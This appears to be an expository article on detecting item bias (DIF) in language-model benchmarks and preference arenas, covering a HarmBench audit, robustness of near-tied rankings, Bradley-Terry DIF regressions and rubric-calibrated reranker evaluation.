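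Analysts often respond by removing the flagged items from the matching score and repeating the test, a procedure called purification. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) warn in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* that purification can fail when several items are biased, because biased items may mask one another's bias or make fair items look biased.

They also point out that if every item favours X by the same amount, no method can tell from the answers alone whether the items are biased or X's models are more able. To separate the two, an analyst needs some items known to be fair, called anchors, or has to assume that most items are fair. When all items discriminate equally well, it is enough for more than half of them to be fair. In the example, the 60 fair questions would outnumber the 40 leaked ones. If 60 had leaked, the same assumption would lead the analyst to treat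 the leaked questions as normal and the fair ones as biased against X.

Tests for item bias can report bias where there is none, because a total score measures ability imprecisely. In simulations for *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025), the groups differed in average ability and no item was biased, but the tests still reported bias 10% to 15% of the time, more often than they were designed to.

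### An audit of a safety benchmark

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to get models to do something harmful. HarmBench is part of HELM Safety, a suite of safety tests whose results Stanford researchers combine into one score. Two LLM judges rate each response, and Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both gave it full marks. This left 398 usable items and 81 models.

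They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. They used an IRT model to estimate each model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, sorted the models into three bands by that estimate, and calculated the Mantel-Haenszel statistic for each item within the bands.

Testing 398 items at the usual 5% level would produce about 20 false flags even if none were biased. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of responses with no difference between the developers and recorded the largest statistic in each. They flagged an item in the real data only if its statistic exceeded 95% of these largest values. If the simulation is realistic, an unbiased test has a 5% chance of producing any flags.

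The screen flagged 13 items, and a logistic regression check flagged 17. Stewart and colleagues then repeated the analysis with separate ability scores for HarmBench's three kinds of item: direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Only 1 item remained flagged in the screen, and 2 in the logistic regression check. A comparison of closed and open models produced no flags, even though closed models scored 0.78 on average and open models 0.51.

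Most of the 13 flags may have arisen because the total score mixes different abilities. Whether a model reproduces a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text, which has little to do with refusing to help build a weapon. If two models have the same total, but one does better on copyright and the other on direct requests, matching on the total makes the copyright items look biased. An IRT model with three abilities also predicted held-out responses better than any model with one ability.

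But the separate scores might also hide real differences. If one developer's models were worse at refusing every cybercrime request, matching models on a cybercrime score would remove both the flags and the evidence of that difference. When Stewart and colleagues used separate scores for seven subjects, the Mantel-Haenszel screen still flagged two items, both about cybercrime.

The sample is also small, averaging about 11 OpenAI and Anthropic models per band, so the screen may detect only large biases. The simulation treats models as independent, but those from the same developer share training methods, so some of the original 13 flags may be false.

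### Do close rankings survive a change of items?

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, examined how DIF affects rankings. They used five benchmarks with answer keys and models from five families: Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi. Most of the method is designed to keep the choice of items separate from the models being ranked:

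1. Divide the people and organisations that uploaded the models into two halves.
2. In one half, estimate each model's abilities without using its family. The procedure allowed for many separate abilities, up to 128 on some benchmarks.
3. For each item, estimate how much better or worse each family does than those abilities predict. The gap between the most and least favoured families is the item's DIF.
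4. Group the items by subject and easiness, and keep the half of each group with the least DIF. Weight the items so that each group counts as much as before.
5. Score the other half of the models on these items, then swap the halves and repeat.

As a control, Zheng and Yang drew 1,000 random sets with the same number of items from each group. They then looked at pairs of models that came from different families and uploaders and had original scores within 1 percentage point of each other. The table shows how often the order of the models in a pair reversed.

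| Benchmark | Low-DIF items | Random items (median) | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% | 28.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% | 16.9 |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% | 24.4 |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% | 19.5 |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% | −0.9 |

A lead of less than a point on MMLU-Pro was hardly better than chance at predicting which model would lead on the low-DIF items. The rankings as a whole changed little, since only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families reversed.

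Family differences explain only part of this. On the first four benchmarks, close pairs from the same family also reversed about 10 points more often than with random items, and the increase was 7 to 18 points larger for pairs from different families. The size of the effect also depends on how the analyst estimates ability. With another method, the difference fell from 24.4 to 9.2 points on MMLU and from 16.9 to 7.5 on BIG-Bench Hard.

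The low-DIF items might also test different skills from the rest. Zheng and Yang checked this by matching each low-DIF item to the discarded item with the most similar ability profile in the same subject and easiness group. On MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, a model's predicted chance of success still typically differed by 26 to 27.5 percentage points between matched items. When they required close matches, they could match less than 0.3% of the low-DIF items' scoring weight on these three benchmarks. The experiment therefore shows that close rankings depend on the choice of items, but it can't show whether removing family bias or changing the mix of skills reversed them.

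The family differences correlated at 0.31 to 0.59 between the two halves, so they aren't just noise. But no family gained on every benchmark, and none of the content features labelled by two LLMs reliably distinguished high-DIF items from the others. Zheng and Yang don't claim that the low-DIF items make a better test.

### A version for preference votes

Both studies score each response separately as pass or fail. A preference vote compares two models, so an equivalent test has to match pairs of models by the gap between their overall scores. It also has to test groups of prompts rather than single prompts, because most Arena prompts have only one vote.

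Suppose an evaluator takes all comparisons in which a model from family F leads a model from another family by 0.1 to 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The model from F should win about 55% of them. If it wins 55% on most prompts but 65% on prompts about spreadsheets, the odds ratio is (65/35) / (55/45) = 1.52, close to the threshold for moderate DIF. The evaluator can repeat this for other rating gaps and pool the results.

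A regression can use all the votes at once:

log-odds that A beats B = (1 + κg) × [s(A) − s(B)] + δg × (fA − fB)

Here g is 1 for prompts in the group being tested and 0 otherwise, and f is 1 for models from family F and 0 for others. δ is the extra advantage these prompts give F. If both models belong to F, the last term is zero, so a vote between them doesn't directly help estimate δ.

The κ term accounts for prompts that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than usual. Without it, a strong family could look favoured by prompts that are only more discriminating. If F's models are 0.5 better than their opponents on average and hard prompts double every gap, a regression without κ would give F an extra advantage of about 0.5 on hard prompts. To check for non-uniform bias, the evaluator could also let δ vary with the gap between the two models.

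A bias shared by all the prompts still counts as quality, as does a judge's constant leaning. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the general condition for separating the effects of covariates from the competitors' scores, and a bias shared by all the prompts does not meet it. The evaluator can therefore only find prompts that favour F more than other prompts do, and should leave suspect prompts out when estimating the overall scores.

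The test also needs many votes. For evenly matched pairs, with plenty of votes on other prompts, about 170 decisive votes in the prompt group give an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.53 at the 5% level. Testing five families on 53 topics means 265 tests, and correcting the cutoff for that many tests raises the votes needed to about 460. Detecting a smaller advantage at that cutoff, such as a 55% win rate where 50% was expected, would take about 2,100 votes.

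Jung and colleagues divided an Arena release into 53 topics, with an average of about 1,850 decisive votes per topic. A family that faced other families in a quarter of those votes would have about 460, just enough to detect a moderate bias but not a small one. More votes also can't make up for a family having few models. If a family has three models and one is unusually good at spreadsheets, the test may flag the whole family.

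When votes are scarce, a penalty on large effects can help. *Bradley-Terry Rankings for Recommender Systems Across Dataset Taxonomies* (2026) lets dataset features affect each competitor differently, with a penalty that pulls these effects closer together across competitors. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) describes a method that repeatedly splits judges by their characteristics wherever the Bradley-Terry scores differ. An evaluator who doesn't know which groups to test could adapt this method to split prompts.

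### Bias or skill?

When a DIF test flags an item, something other than overall ability affects the result. Cichrová and colleagues recommend keeping the item if that factor is part of what the test is meant to measure. In Jung and colleagues' data, a DIF test would probably flag the data-processing prompts as favouring Claude models, but removing them would hide that advantage, which is what a data analyst most needs to know about.

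*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard the same questions are in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48% of the items showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English. The figure was 63% for Swahili and Telugu, so an analyst can't safely assume that most of the items are fair. An item could be flagged because it was badly translated, which is a fault in the test, or because the models have a poor grasp of the language, which matters to anyone who will use them in that language.

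Other differences have less to do with skill. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) estimates how much better or worse each model does depending on which answer is correct. A model that tends to answer "yes", for example, gains when "yes" is right. Removing this effect changed the models' ranking on BIG-Bench Hard, where two were only seven answers apart out of 5,761.

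With preference votes, a flag may also reflect the tastes of the people who write those prompts. If the prompts have right answers, the evaluator can check whether F's models are more accurate on them. Otherwise, the evaluator could ask other people to judge the same responses. If F's advantage disappears, it probably came from the original voters' tastes.

### A common scale for different prompts

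DIF analysis treats shared items as a possible source of bias, but these items can also make separate judgements comparable. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way to evaluate rerankers, which order search results by relevance. Comparing the documents found for one query shows which is best, but not whether any of them is good. The best document for one query may answer it fully, while the best for another may barely mention the topic.

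Their method has an LLM judge compare the documents for each query, ten at a time, and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. The judge also checks every document against five yes/no criteria, from whether it is on the right topic to whether it covers the topic in depth. An IRT model then links the two:

log-odds that a document meets criterion c = γc × (τ × s + α − βc)

Here s is the document's Bradley-Terry score, βc is how hard the criterion is to meet, and γc is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. Each criterion's β and γ are the same for every query, while α shifts and τ stretches each query's scores to fit. Suppose the top documents for two queries both have s = 2 and τ = 1, but α is 0 for the first query and −3 for the second. With Schmidt and colleagues' estimates for "directly answers the question" (γ = 1.16, β = 0.71), the first document has an 82% chance of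 meeting the criterion and the second has a 12% chance.

They compared the results with grades from 46 paid annotators. Across queries, the correlation between the documents' average score and their average human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. A document that people found useful outranked one they didn't 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmarks' existing labels (counting ties as half). In 185 comparisons of two rerankers, either the old metric or the new one agreed with the annotators' choice, but not both. The new metric was the one that agreed in 72.4% of these, against about 53% expected by chance.

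The annotators answered questions similar to the judge's criteria, which probably helped the method. Cohere, which funded the work, also sells two of the 14 rerankers tested.

The method assumes that the criteria themselves have no DIF. If "directly answers the question" is harder to meet for open-ended queries, good documents for those queries will score too low. Schmidt and colleagues found that criteria fitted on other datasets predicted the judge's answers on a new dataset much better than average pass rates did. This is some evidence that the criteria work similarly across datasets.

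They suggest that arenas could use a shared rubric too. It could show whether a model won because its answer was good or because its opponent's was worse, and would put the size of each win on a common scale. But it wouldn't remove a bias towards one model family, because the calibration never changes the order of the answers to a prompt.
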